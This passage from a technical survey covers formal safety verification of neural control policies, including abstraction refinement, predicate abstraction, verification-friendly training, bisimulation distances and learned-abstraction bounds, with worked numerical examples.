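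4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. The path breaks at some cell where the states that the system can reach are not the ones that lead to the next cell. Split that cell to separate the two groups, and go back to step 1.

In this version of the car example, gaps are in whole metres and the brakes never fail. A badly trained controller brakes only at gaps of 12 metres or less. Braking widens the gap by 4 metres, and closing up narrows it by 4. The car starts with a gap of 12 metres. The cells are near (under 10, unsafe), middle (10 to 19) and far (20 or more).

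In the first round, the model has a transition from middle to near, because a car at 13 metres moves to 9. The counterexample starts in the middle cell and moves to the near one. But the real car starts at 12 metres and moves to 16, so the counterexample is spurious. The only state reached so far is 12, and only 13 leads from the middle cell to the near one, so we make 13 a cell of its own.

In the second round, we find a longer path, from the middle cell to 13 and then to the near cell. The first step exists because the car closes up from 17 to 13. This path is also spurious, since the car goes from 12 to 16, so we split off 17.

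The middle cell now contains 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 19. The car moves from these gaps to 14, 15, 16, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 15 respectively, all in the same cell. The third check finds no path to the near cell, so a car that starts at any of these eight gaps stays safe forever. The controller is still flawed, because a car that started at 17 metres would go to 13 and then 9. For that start, step 3 would have confirmed a real violation.

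The first split had to separate 12 from 13, but the other gaps could have gone on either side. If we had split off 12 alone, the other cell would have contained both 16 and 13, and the model would still have had a path from 12 through that cell to the near cell. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a counterexample is NP-hard, so they use a faster rule that gives a good split but not always the coarsest.

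They also generate the first set of cells automatically, from conditions in the program such as $x<y$. Two states share a cell if they make the same conditions true. In their example, two variables with three values each have nine combinations, which fall into five cells. They tested the method on a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, which the two model checkers they tried could not handle without it because of its size. After three refinements, the method found a subtle error.

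### Violations made of many paths

In a probabilistic model, a single path is usually not enough to show a violation. Suppose the car's brakes fail one time in ten, as in the original example, and we ask whether the probability of a crash within ten steps is at most 0.3. Starting from 12 metres, the car can crash at the first, third, fifth, seventh or ninth step. The first four of these paths have probabilities of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729. The first three add up to about 0.27 and all four to about 0.34, so a counterexample needs at least four paths. If the brakes failed only one time in a thousand, and we asked whether the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.5, a counterexample would need at least 693 paths.

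Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang extended the loop to probabilistic systems in 2008. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) describe how it works in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. The model checker first finds an abstract adversary and start state whose failure probability exceeds the limit. The method then collects abstract paths to failure, starting with the most probable, and tests each one as in the ordinary loop.

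Even if every path is real, the counterexample may be spurious, because the paths may need different starting states. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and two paths have a probability of 0.2 each. One is possible only from state $s$ and the other only from state $t$, both in the starting cell. Their total probability in the model is 0.4, but no single starting state allows both paths. A solver therefore looks for the starting state whose possible paths have the highest total probability, which here is 0.2.

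The method must also account for paths it hasn't collected yet. If the model's total failure probability is 0.45, the uncollected paths have a combined probability of 0.05. Even if all of them were possible from $s$, the failure probability from $s$ would be at most 0.25, so the counterexample is spurious and the method splits the starting cell. If the total were 0.6, the uncollected paths could make up the difference, and the method would have to collect more of them before deciding.

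### Separating the agent's choices from the grouping

Spurious violations are harder to recognise when the agent's decisions are not yet fixed, for example when we want to know how well the best possible controller could do. An MDP then represents both what the agent does and where in the cell the system is as the same kind of choice. In 2006, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker proposed separating the two by making the abstraction a two-player game. The first player picks a concrete situation within the cell, and the second picks an action available in that situation.

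Suppose a cell contains two states, $s$ and $t$. In $s$, the agent can choose between actions with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. In $t$, its actions have failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. An ordinary MDP abstraction offers all four actions in the cell, so the minimum failure probability is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.5. Even a careful agent can't achieve that minimum from every state in the cell, because the action with probability 0.1 isn't available in $t$.

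In the game, the second player minimises the failure probability, which comes to 0.1 if the first player also minimises it and 0.2 if the first player maximises it. So from every state in the cell, the lowest failure probability an agent can achieve is between 0.1 and 0.2. The same calculation for the worst possible agent gives 0.3 to 0.5. The gap between each pair of bounds comes only from grouping the states, so a wide gap indicates that the cell needs splitting. Separating $s$ from $t$ closes both gaps.

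Bacci and Parker mention stochastic games as similar to their interval models. In their setting, a trained network already fixes the agent's choices, so only the first player remains.

### Predicate abstraction of neural policies

A network's decision boundaries don't appear as conditions in a program, so the first step of Clarke's method doesn't carry over directly. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) starts from a set of predicates, which are linear conditions on the state such as $x\ge y$. An abstract state is one assignment of true or false to every predicate. The state variables are bounded integers, so the concrete system is finite but may be far too large to enumerate.

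To decide whether the model has a transition from abstract state $A$ to $A'$ by some action, they use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The solver checks whether $A$ contains a concrete state where the action is possible, the network picks that action, and the result is in $A'$. If there is no such state, they leave the transition out.

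For example, let $x$ and $y$ range from 0 to 5, with $x\ge y$ as the only predicate. An action that subtracts 1 from $x$ is possible when $x\ge y$, and it can make the predicate false, for instance at $x=y=1$. But the network may never select the action in such a state, so the full query adds a constraint for every neuron and requires the output for this action to be the largest.

These constraints make the queries slow to solve. To speed them up, Vinzent and colleagues first let the variables take any real value, which allows them to use Marabou, a solver specialised in neural networks. If the relaxed query has no solution, neither does the original. If Marabou returns a fraction such as $x=2.5$, they run it again with $x\le2$ and with $x\ge3$, and repeat this until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out. The result is exact, and each query needs only one copy of the network,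 whereas unrolling the system over time needs one copy for every step.

The experiments covered a racetrack, a block-stacking task, the 8-puzzle and a truck that must cross a bridge without being overloaded. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In the block and puzzle tasks, moves could fail. The method allows for a failure at any time, so its proofs hold however often moves fail.

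With hand-picked predicates, the method proved the block-stacking policies completely safe, and for the 8-puzzle it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states safe. On the racetrack it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every concrete state. Listing every state the network reached solved the racetrack in less than a second but ran out of memory on the other tasks. Unrolling found some short violations, but outside the racetrack it never checked more than seven steps.

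With few predicates, the cells were large and the network queries were slow, but the number of abstract states grew exponentially as predicates were added. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, the 2023 follow-up by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, added the refinement loop to find good predicates automatically.

Neural policies introduce a new kind of spurious counterexample, where the environment allows every step of a path but the network would choose a different action at one of them. To detect this, the method finds one concrete run that follows the path in the environment and evaluates the network at each state. Suppose the path requires "left", but the run reaches $x=3$ and the network picks "right" there. The solver has already found another state in the same cell, say $x=6$, where the network picks "left". The method adds the predicate $x<6$, which separates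 the two states, along with the conditions at earlier steps that determine whether $x<6$ will hold. The network's true boundary may be at 4 or 5, and finding it may take further rounds.

This test examines only one run per round, so it can miss a real violation by another run along the same path. Vinzent and colleagues nevertheless prove that the method is complete, meaning that it always ends with either a proof of safety or a real violation. It ends because every refinement separates at least two concrete states that shared a cell, and a finite system allows only finitely many such separations.

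In practice, the time limit matters more than this proof. Of the 27 policies Vinzent and colleagues tested, the method proved 14 safe and found violations in 6, and the other 7 were still undecided after 12 hours. None of the general-purpose algorithms they tried in the model checker nuXmv proved any policy safe, although some found violations faster. Network size had a large effect on proof time. For one task with four blocks, the proof took 6 minutes with 16 neurons per layer, 10 minutes with 32 and 7 hours with 64. They put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, although two of the successful proofs used more than 120.

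The 2026 version by Vinzent and colleagues combines this loop with the probabilistic one, and its bounds have no step limit. It needs four tests for spurious counterexamples. Two check whether each path is possible, one in the environment and one under the network. The other two check whether the set of paths has enough probability from a single starting state, first in the environment and then under the network. An exact version of the last test would require optimising over the network itself, so they use a simpler test that can confirm a violation but can't always rule one out.

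Repeating the procedure with different limits gives upper and lower bounds on the failure probability. The lower bound comes from violations confirmed in the concrete system, which the interval models described earlier couldn't provide. Vinzent and colleagues report that the bounds are non-trivial on probabilistic versions of their benchmarks, where standard probabilistic model checkers solved almost nothing.

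### Training a network to be verifiable

All of these methods take a trained network and try to find cells that suit it. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead choose the cells first and train the network to act on them. For example, a car on a hill at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01 might be in the cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. The network receives these four bounds instead of the exact state, so it must choose the same action everywhere in the cell.

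To build the finite model, we then only have to run the network once for each cell and compute where the environment can take that cell under the resulting action. We don't need to analyse the network's weights, and its size hardly matters. But the network chooses the same action throughout a cell, so large cells may hurt its performance, and small ones make verification take more computation. Jin and colleagues set the cell size by hand.

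*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, refines the abstraction during training. It starts with large cells, trains the network and checks the finite model. If a property fails, it splits the cells where the failure occurs and resumes training. To limit the number of new cells, it splits only along the variables that the property mentions. For example, if the car has to reach a certain position, *Trainify* halves the cell's position range and leaves its velocity range unchanged.

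Unlike Clarke's loop, *Trainify* never tests whether a counterexample is real. The network changes in the next round of training anyway, so an unnecessary split adds time but doesn't invalidate the final check.

In tests on six control tasks, with networks of up to three layers of 200 neurons, *Trainify* verified all 16 combinations of network and property. Verisig 2.0, which computes the states that a neural controller can reach, was tested on conventionally trained networks. It verified 8 of the 16 combinations, returned "unknown" for 2 and didn't support the other 6. These counts overstate the difference in verification power. Simulations found real violations in the two "unknown" cases, so no sound tool could have verified them. Verisig therefore verified every supported property that held. *Trainify* supported more kinds of property and produced networks that satisfied them.

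The reward was higher than with conventional training for four of the ten networks, equal for four and lower for two. Both lower rewards were on a task called B2 (−29 against −26, and −27 against −24), and Jin and colleagues consider the differences negligible. The two conventional networks on B2 were also the ones that sometimes missed the target region in simulation, so the lower rewards may partly result from reaching it reliably. Training took longer in most cases, and about twice as long on the Tora task, where the controller has to steady a cart on a spring. Verification was often much faster. For a mountain car with a network of two layers of 200 neurons, it took 29 seconds, compared with about an hour for Verisig.

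One step in *Trainify* could undermine its guarantee. To find which states can follow from a cell, it computes the highest and lowest value of each variable with SciPy, a general numerical library. If the optimiser stops at a local maximum below the true one, the resulting box is too small and the model isn't sound. One box in the paper's example is too small. It gives the car's next velocity as between −0.0035 and 0.0165, but by the stated formula, a car at position 0.2 with velocity 0.02 reaches a velocity of 0.0189. This may be only an error in the text, but a worst-case guarantee would still need an optimiser with proven bounds.

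Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, published in 2023, allow more variation within a cell. Their network receives the cell and outputs the coefficients of a linear rule, such as $a=b+c_1x_1+c_2x_2$, which then computes the action from the exact state. The controller can therefore respond to small changes within a cell, and far fewer cells are enough to reach the same reward:

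| Task | State variables | Cells with one action each | Cells with a linear rule each |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B2 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 254 | 16 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 412 | 1 |

Rewards during training were similar to those of ordinary networks, but training took 6% to 30% longer on these four tasks. After training, a standard tool for systems with continuous motion can check the linear rules directly. It verified all 26 test cases. Polar, a tool for ordinary neural controllers, verified 20 with conventional networks, and Verisig verified 9. The largest speed-up was from 1,443 seconds to 3.3. For the quadrotor, the new method covered 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while the other two tools completed two steps in two hours.

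The quadrotor result is less surprising given that its controller has only one cell. With three control inputs and twelve state variables, it amounts to three linear formulas with 39 coefficients in total. The hidden layers helped find these coefficients during training, but verification doesn't require them. Even so, Tian and colleagues show that on some tasks a much simpler controller earns about as much reward as a neural one. It's less clear how useful this approach is for tasks that need more than a few linear rules.

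The controllers in these experiments always choose the same action in a given state. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, extend training on cells to policies that choose actions probabilistically. A network trained this way takes a cell as input and outputs one set of action probabilities for every state in it, so the finite model doesn't need intervals for those probabilities. They report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method.

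### When refinement doesn't finish

The proof that refinement ends assumes finitely many concrete states. In a continuous system, the loop may go on forever. Suppose a number $x$ starts at 1 and halves at every step, and only $x=0$ is unsafe. Then $x$ never reaches 0. But if we always cut intervals in half, one of them contains both 0 and some small positive numbers, and $x$ eventually enters it. Each refinement shrinks that interval and delays the spurious violation by one step, but never removes it.

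The single predicate $x>0$ would settle the question at once, so the choice of cuts can matter more than their number. The 2026 method by Vinzent and colleagues uses the unsafe condition as its first predicate, which gives exactly this cut. *Trainify* cuts intervals in half in a continuous state space and also retrains the network between rounds, and Jin and colleagues don't prove that its loop ends. (TriCEGAR, a more recent system, applies refinement to abstractions built from traces of language-model agents.)

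Even if the loop would eventually end, the model may become too large first. Eighty predicates have about $10^{24}$ combinations of true and false, and the method is practical only because the system reaches a tiny fraction of them. In the worst case, refinement continues until every cell contains a single concrete state, as happened on the racetrack.

A yes-or-no check that runs out of time may leave the question open, but if a probabilistic analysis stops early, its best upper bound on the failure probability is still valid, because every intermediate model is sound. If the limit is 0.05 and the bound has fallen from 0.6 to 0.08, we have proved that the failure probability is at most 0.08, but not that it is within the limit. The closer the limit is to the true probability, the finer the cells generally have to be.

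## Can bisimulation certify an abstraction that was itself learned?

The methods above need a model of the environment because they compute every place a cell can lead to. Without such a model, we can still train a network to group states and fit a finite model to recorded behaviour, but training doesn't guarantee that the finite model includes everything the real system can do. To apply a result about the finite model to the real system, we need to know how much their behaviour differs, and the usual starting point is bisimulation.

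### Merging states exactly

A bisimulation groups states without losing anything about their future behaviour. Kemeny and Snell introduced the idea for Markov chains under the name "lumpability", and Larsen and Skou adapted it in 1989 to chains whose states carry labels such as "unsafe". A division of the states into classes is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same class have the same label and

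$$\sum_{u\in C}P(s,u)=\sum_{u\in C}P(t,u)\quad\text{for every class } C.$$

For MDPs, which Givan, Dean and Greig studied in 2003, this must hold for each action separately, and the rewards must match too.

Suppose a car is always in one of four states. It is driving normally in A and B, and the other two states, "crashed" and "parked", are permanent.

| From | To A | To B | To crashed | To parked |
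|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The driving states A and B have different probabilities of moving to A, but each moves to one of the two driving states with probability 0.8, crashes with probability 0.1 and parks with probability 0.1, so we can merge them. The resulting three-state chain has exactly the same crash probability as the original at every horizon, and this probability approaches 0.5 in the long run, whereas most sound abstractions give only an upper bound. Leading model checkers merge bisimilar states to shrink their models, and Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* that this can make verification much faster.

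If B's probability of crashing changes to 0.101 and its probability of parking to 0.099, A and B are no longer bisimilar, and no states can be merged. Yet the long-run probability of a crash is 0.5017 from A and 0.5023 from B, so for most purposes the two states are still the same. A model fitted to data will almost never have exactly equal probabilities, if only because of sampling error. We therefore need a measure of how nearly bisimilar two states are.

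### Measuring the distance between states

In 2004, Desharnais and colleagues published such a measure for Markov processes, and Ferns, Panangaden and Precup published one for MDPs with rewards. Each is a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different states, and it is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar.

The definition compares two states by running their next steps side by side. A coupling $\omega$ of $P(s,\cdot)$ and $P(t,\cdot)$ is a joint distribution over pairs of next states in which each half of the pair has the correct probabilities. The distance $d$ satisfies

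$$d(s,t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the labels differ}\\ \gamma\,\min_{\omega}\sum_{u,v}\omega(u,v)\,d(u,v) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The minimum is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions. If each unit of probability moved from $u$ to $v$ adds $d(u,v)$ to a total, this distance is the smallest total needed to turn one distribution into the other. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes differences count for less the later they appear. Because $d$ appears on both sides of the equation, it is a fixed point. The fixed point is unique for $\gamma<1$, and for $\gamma=1$ we take the smallest one.

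In the altered car example with $\gamma=1$, the best coupling makes both cars crash with probability 0.1, park with probability 0.099 and move to A with probability 0.3. With probability 0.5, the first car moves to B and the second to A, so they are again in different driving states, at distance $d$. With the remaining probability of 0.001, one parks and the other crashes, which gives a distance of 1. So $d=0.001+0.5d$, which gives $d=0.002$. The crash probabilities of A and B therefore differ by at most 0.002 at any horizon, and in the long run they differ by only 0.0007.

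A small change in one probability can also change the distance greatly. Suppose A now always stays in its state, while B stays with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise crashes. If $\varepsilon=0$, the two are bisimilar and their distance is 0. For any positive $\varepsilon$, the equation becomes $d=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)d$, and its only solution is 1, because B will eventually crash and A never will. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, B has a 1% chance of crashing within ten steps and a 63% chance within a thousand. If someone estimated $\varepsilon$ as 0 because a few hundred recorded steps contained no crash, merging the two states would hide B's risk of crashing.

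Fatmi and colleagues propose a stricter relation to avoid this. Two states are robustly bisimilar if some coupling brings them to the same state with probability 1. In the original four-state chain, A and B have a 0.5 chance of meeting at every step, so they eventually do. In the chain where A never moves, they never meet. Fatmi and colleagues prove that robustly bisimilar states stay close together under any sufficiently small change to the probabilities, and give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding them. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) studies related questions, such as whether any choice of probabilities would make two given states equivalent.

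Discounting also removes the jump. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the distance is about 0.09, and it shrinks to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does. But with this discount factor, a crash at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

### From losses to a bound

A learned abstraction has an encoder, a function $\phi$ that maps each concrete state to a simpler one, known as a latent state. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, worked with Atari games, in which one screen image has 33,600 values. In Pong, the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play. They train an encoder together with a latent model that has its own rewards $\bar R$ and transition probabilities $\bar P$, and they penalise two kinds of error:

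$$L_R=\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,a)-\bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|,\qquad L_P=\mathbb{E}\,W\big(\phi P(\cdot\,|\,s,a),\ \bar P(\cdot\,|\,\phi(s),a)\big).$$

The reward loss $L_R$ is the average error in the predicted reward. The transition loss $L_P$ is the average Wasserstein distance $W$ between the true distribution of the next latent state, $\phi P$, and the predicted one. With finitely many latent states, we can set the distance between any two different ones to 1. Then $W$ is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong latent states. For example, if the next latent state is X with probability 0.7 and Y with probability 0.3, and the model predicts 0.6 and 0.4, then $W=0.1$.

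These losses limit how wrong the latent model can be about the future. Let $V(s)$ be the expected total reward from $s$, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, and let $\bar V$ be the same for the latent model. The policy chooses its actions from the latent state, so it makes the same choices in both models. Let $s'$ be the real next state and $z'$ the next state in the latent model. Then

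$$|V(s)-\bar V(\phi(s))|\le \mathbb{E}\,|R-\bar R|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,|V(s')-\bar V(\phi(s'))|+\gamma\,\big|\mathbb{E}\,\bar V(\phi(s'))-\mathbb{E}\,\bar V(z')\big|.$$

The last term is at most $\gamma K$ times the Wasserstein distance, where $K$ limits how much $\bar V$ can change per unit of distance between latent states. Now average over the states that the policy visits in the long run, and let $\Delta$ be the average of the left-hand side. One step later, the policy is still visiting states in the same proportions, so the middle term averages to $\gamma\Delta$. This gives $\Delta\le L_R+\gamma\Delta+\gamma K L_P$, and therefore

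$$\Delta\le\frac{L_R+\gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

If we use the largest loss over all states and actions instead of the average, the same argument gives a worst-case bound that holds for every state. But as Gelada and colleagues point out, measuring the largest loss is usually infeasible because data is missing from many parts of the state space.

For safety, the bound applies to the discounted probability of failure, which weights a failure at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. There are no rewards to predict, and $K=1$ is enough because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If the encoder never maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same abstract state, the bound becomes $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$.

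| Discount $\gamma$ | Multiplier | Bound if $L_P=0.01$ | $L_P$ needed for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 9.99 | 0.00005 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 0.99 is almost useless and a bound of 9.99 is completely useless. But the multiplier partly reflects a real effect, because small errors at each step can accumulate. Suppose the latent model predicts that a car will stay safe forever, while the real car has a 0.01 chance of crashing at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted probability of a crash is 0 in the model but about 0.5 in reality, a difference about fifty times the one-step error of 0.01.

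### Distilling a policy into a model that can be checked

Gelada and colleagues use continuous latent states, which a standard model checker can't enumerate, and they assume a deterministic environment in order to train on their losses. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, removed both restrictions. Their method has five steps:

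1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Run it, record what happens, and train an encoder that turns each state into a string of bits. At the same time, learn a latent model and a new policy that chooses actions from the bits alone. This is the distilled policy.
3. Run the distilled policy in the real environment and estimate the losses.
4. Compute the probability of failure in the latent model.
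5. Use the losses to bound the difference between that number and the real one.

The bit strings had 9 to 16 bits, so the models had between 512 and 65,536 states. The encoder copies labels such as "unsafe" into some of the bits, so safe and unsafe states never share a code.

$L_P$ is difficult to estimate from recorded steps because it depends on the whole distribution of next states from each state, and each recorded step contains only one next state. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on it by averaging, over the recorded steps, the total probability that the latent model gave to outcomes other than the one that occurred. By their formula, about 33,000 steps are enough to estimate this average to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. Keeping the resulting error in the failure bound below 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$ takes about 330 million steps.

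This estimate can be high even for a perfect model. If the next latent state depends on a fair coin flip, a perfect latent model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. Its true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5. To bring the estimate down to 0.0005, the model would have to assign an average probability of 99.95% to the outcome that occurs. So at $\gamma=0.99$, this method can give a tight bound only if the latent model is almost deterministic.

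Grouping states introduces randomness of its own. Suppose a car moves forward exactly 1 metre per step, and each latent state covers 10 metres. The best latent model stays in the same latent state with probability 0.9 and moves to the next one with probability 0.1. The average loss is $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$, and this is the true loss, because the car's position within the 10 metres determines its next latent state. At $\gamma=0.99$, the failure bound is about 18. Yet the model's long-run predictions may be quite good, because its car takes ten steps on average to cross each stretch and the real car takes exactly ten.

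In the 2021 experiments, most of the trained models had a transition loss between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues' inequality bounds the distance between labelled states by this loss multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is larger than the loss whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. They nevertheless write that the loss values bound the average bisimulation distance and the difference in value.

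### Training on the bound itself

The 2021 method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. Its training objective contains a substitute for the transition loss, so a good training score doesn't guarantee a small transition loss. The encoder also tends to give nearly all states the same code. On the cart-pole task, it used only two codes unless training gave extra weight to states with rare codes.

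*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) puts the losses themselves into the training objective. It also adds a term that pushes the distilled policy towards visiting the same states as the original policy, because the bound applies to states that the distilled policy visits, while the training data comes from the original policy.

They also fixed a flaw in the latent model, which had predicted each bit of the next bit string independently. Suppose the agent, from some state, reaches its goal half the time and an unsafe state the other half. The "goal" bit and the "unsafe" bit then each have probability 0.5, so independent predictions give probability 0.25 to a state that is both. The new version predicts the bits one after another, each depending on those before it.

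They tested this on five standard control tasks and, for each task, selected the distilled policy with the best balance of performance and losses. For cart-pole and the lunar lander, failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle. For the mountain car and the acrobot (a two-link pendulum), it means missing the goal. For the pendulum, it means not reaching and staying in a safe region. All failure probabilities use $\gamma=0.99$. The last column is the transition loss multiplied by 99.

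| Task | State variables | Latent states | Transition loss | Discounted failure in the latent model | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

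Every bound in the last column is far above 1, so none rules out any failure probability. Even the lunar lander's loss would have to be about 260 times smaller to give a bound of 0.05. The failure probabilities are therefore estimates, although the theorem behind the method would give a real statistical guarantee if the losses were small enough.

Discounting also makes the failure probabilities look lower than they would over a fixed horizon. A failure within 100 steps counts for at least $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, of an immediate one. The cart-pole figure of 0.032 therefore allows a failure probability of up to 0.087 within 100 steps, and this bound holds only for the latent model.

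The method compresses policies well. Distillation was up to ten times faster than in 2021, and the distilled policies earned rewards as high as the originals' and sometimes higher. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted reward computed in the latent model with the average from real runs. The two differed by 0.04 for the lunar lander and by 2.2 to 4.3 for the other tasks. These differences are fairly small, because the paper assumes rewards scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which lets the total range from −50 to 50. The latent models therefore seem to be much more accurate than the bounds guarantee. Policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, were harder to distil.

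### Average states and individual states

Even with a small loss, the guarantee would apply only to an average over the states the distilled policy visits. Suppose a car spends one step in 10,000 on ice, and the latent model is completely wrong there and perfect everywhere else. The transition loss is 0.0001, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the average error in the failure probability is at most 0.01. But on the ice, the model's failure probability might be 0 when the real one is close to 1.

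Both papers by Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual states. If a non-negative error averages $c$, it can't exceed $c/\xi(s)$ at a state visited with probability $\xi(s)$. For two states that share a code, the bound on their distance is the average bound multiplied by $1/\xi(s_1)+1/\xi(s_2)$. This bound is useful for states the agent visits often. In a continuous environment, however, the probability of visiting any one state is usually zero, so the bound is infinite.

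The starting state often matters most, and the failure probabilities in the table apply to it. If every episode begins in the same state and lasts 200 steps, the agent spends about one step in 200 there, so the error at the start could be 200 times the average bound.

The guarantee covers only the distilled policy, so anyone relying on it has to deploy that policy with its encoder, not the original network. It also assumes that the environment is ergodic, which means that the long-run share of time in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Tasks that restart after every episode meet this condition. Finally, someone must be able to label unsafe states correctly.

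Finally, the recorded steps must come from the distilled policy's long-run distribution in the environment where the policy will run. The formula for the number of steps comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its basic form requires independent samples. Consecutive steps of one run aren't independent, so the stated confidence may be too high unless the samples come from separate runs or are far apart in time.

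### Where exact merging is still possible

If both losses are zero everywhere, no multiplier can make the bound useless. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, study this case. They require the encoder to be a homomorphism: encoding a state and then taking a step in the abstract model must give the same distribution as taking a real step and then encoding the result. In symbols,

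$$\bar P(z'\,|\,\phi(s),a)=\sum_{s':\,\phi(s')=z'}P(s'\,|\,s,a)\quad\text{for every } s,\ a \text{ and } z',$$

and each state must also produce the same observation as its abstract version. They prove that merging the states in each class of an equivalence relation gives a homomorphism exactly when the relation is a bisimulation.

They also prove that properties such as safety transfer through these encoders. For example, if a set of concrete states is safe and the system never leaves it, the same is true of the corresponding set of abstract states in the abstract model. Verification requires the opposite direction, from abstract to concrete, which follows from the equation above. Suppose a set of abstract states is safe and the abstract model never leaves it. Any concrete state the encoder maps into this set is then safe, and all its possible successors also map into the set.

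The same proofs cover value functions and bisimulation distances, so researchers don't need a separate proof for each new variant. But they apply only to exact homomorphisms. Zhang and colleagues leave approximate ones, and practical algorithms for learning them, to future work.

Another way to make exact merging easier is to preserve only the differences a limited agent could notice. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, does this for finite, fully specified environments where the agent sees observations but not the state. The method merges two observation histories if, up to a fixed horizon, no controller with a given amount of memory could get different observations after one than after the other. Nixon proves that the result is the smallest exact model of its kind. The model preserves the expected value of any objective that depends only on observations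 and actions.

One test case is Tiger, a standard puzzle in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before choosing which to open. For ten steps, the method merged 2,047 histories into 1,024 classes. In all 16 tests on Tiger and small grid worlds with objectives based on observations and actions, the best policy for the merged model was also optimal in the original. But finding the best ten-step policy for Tiger took about 1.1 seconds with the original model and 1,200 seconds with the merged one.

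The computation needed for Nixon's exact construction grows exponentially with the horizon. Allowing only controllers that follow the same rule at every step reduces the 1,024 classes to 56, but this merges histories that a controller with a clock could tell apart. For the largest environment in the main experiments, which had 257 states, Nixon used these simpler controllers and only two steps, and presents the result as exploratory, without a guarantee.

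The exact guarantee also doesn't cover objectives that depend on hidden facts. In Tiger, the usual penalty for opening the wrong door depends on where the tiger is, which the observations don't fully determine. Nixon gives a separate bound for approximate merging with such rewards, but describes it as vacuous for the Tiger penalty. The same problem would arise for safety if an agent could enter an unsafe state without its observations showing it.

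## Does an abstraction estimated from data still give a guarantee?

The methods in the previous section learn which states to group. A simpler approach is to fix the cells in advance and learn only the transition probabilities, by counting how often each cell leads to each of the others. This can give a statistical guarantee if the finite model allows for two kinds of error. The first is sampling error, which comes from seeing only finitely many transitions and shrinks as we collect more. The second is grouping error, which more data doesn't remove, because it arises when states in the same cell behave differently.

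### From counts to intervals

Suppose we record $N$ independent steps from some cell under some action, and $n$ of them end in a particular next cell. The natural estimate of the transition probability is $n/N$. To turn it into an interval, we can use Hoeffding's inequality, which Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, compare with their own intervals. With confidence $1-\beta$, the true probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $n/N$, where

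$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 0.01 at 99% confidence, this comes to about 26,500 steps.

A failure bound relies on every interval in the model being right. If each of 1,000 intervals has a 1% chance of being wrong, we should expect up to ten to be wrong. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among the transitions. This works because the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, even if the intervals depend on each other. For 99% confidence that all 1,000 are right, each interval is allowed a 0.00001 chance of being wrong, which raises $N$ to about 61,000. The same $N$ steps can be used to estimate every transition from a given cell and action, so if the 1,000 transitions come from 100 cell-action pairs, the total is about 6.1 million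 steps.

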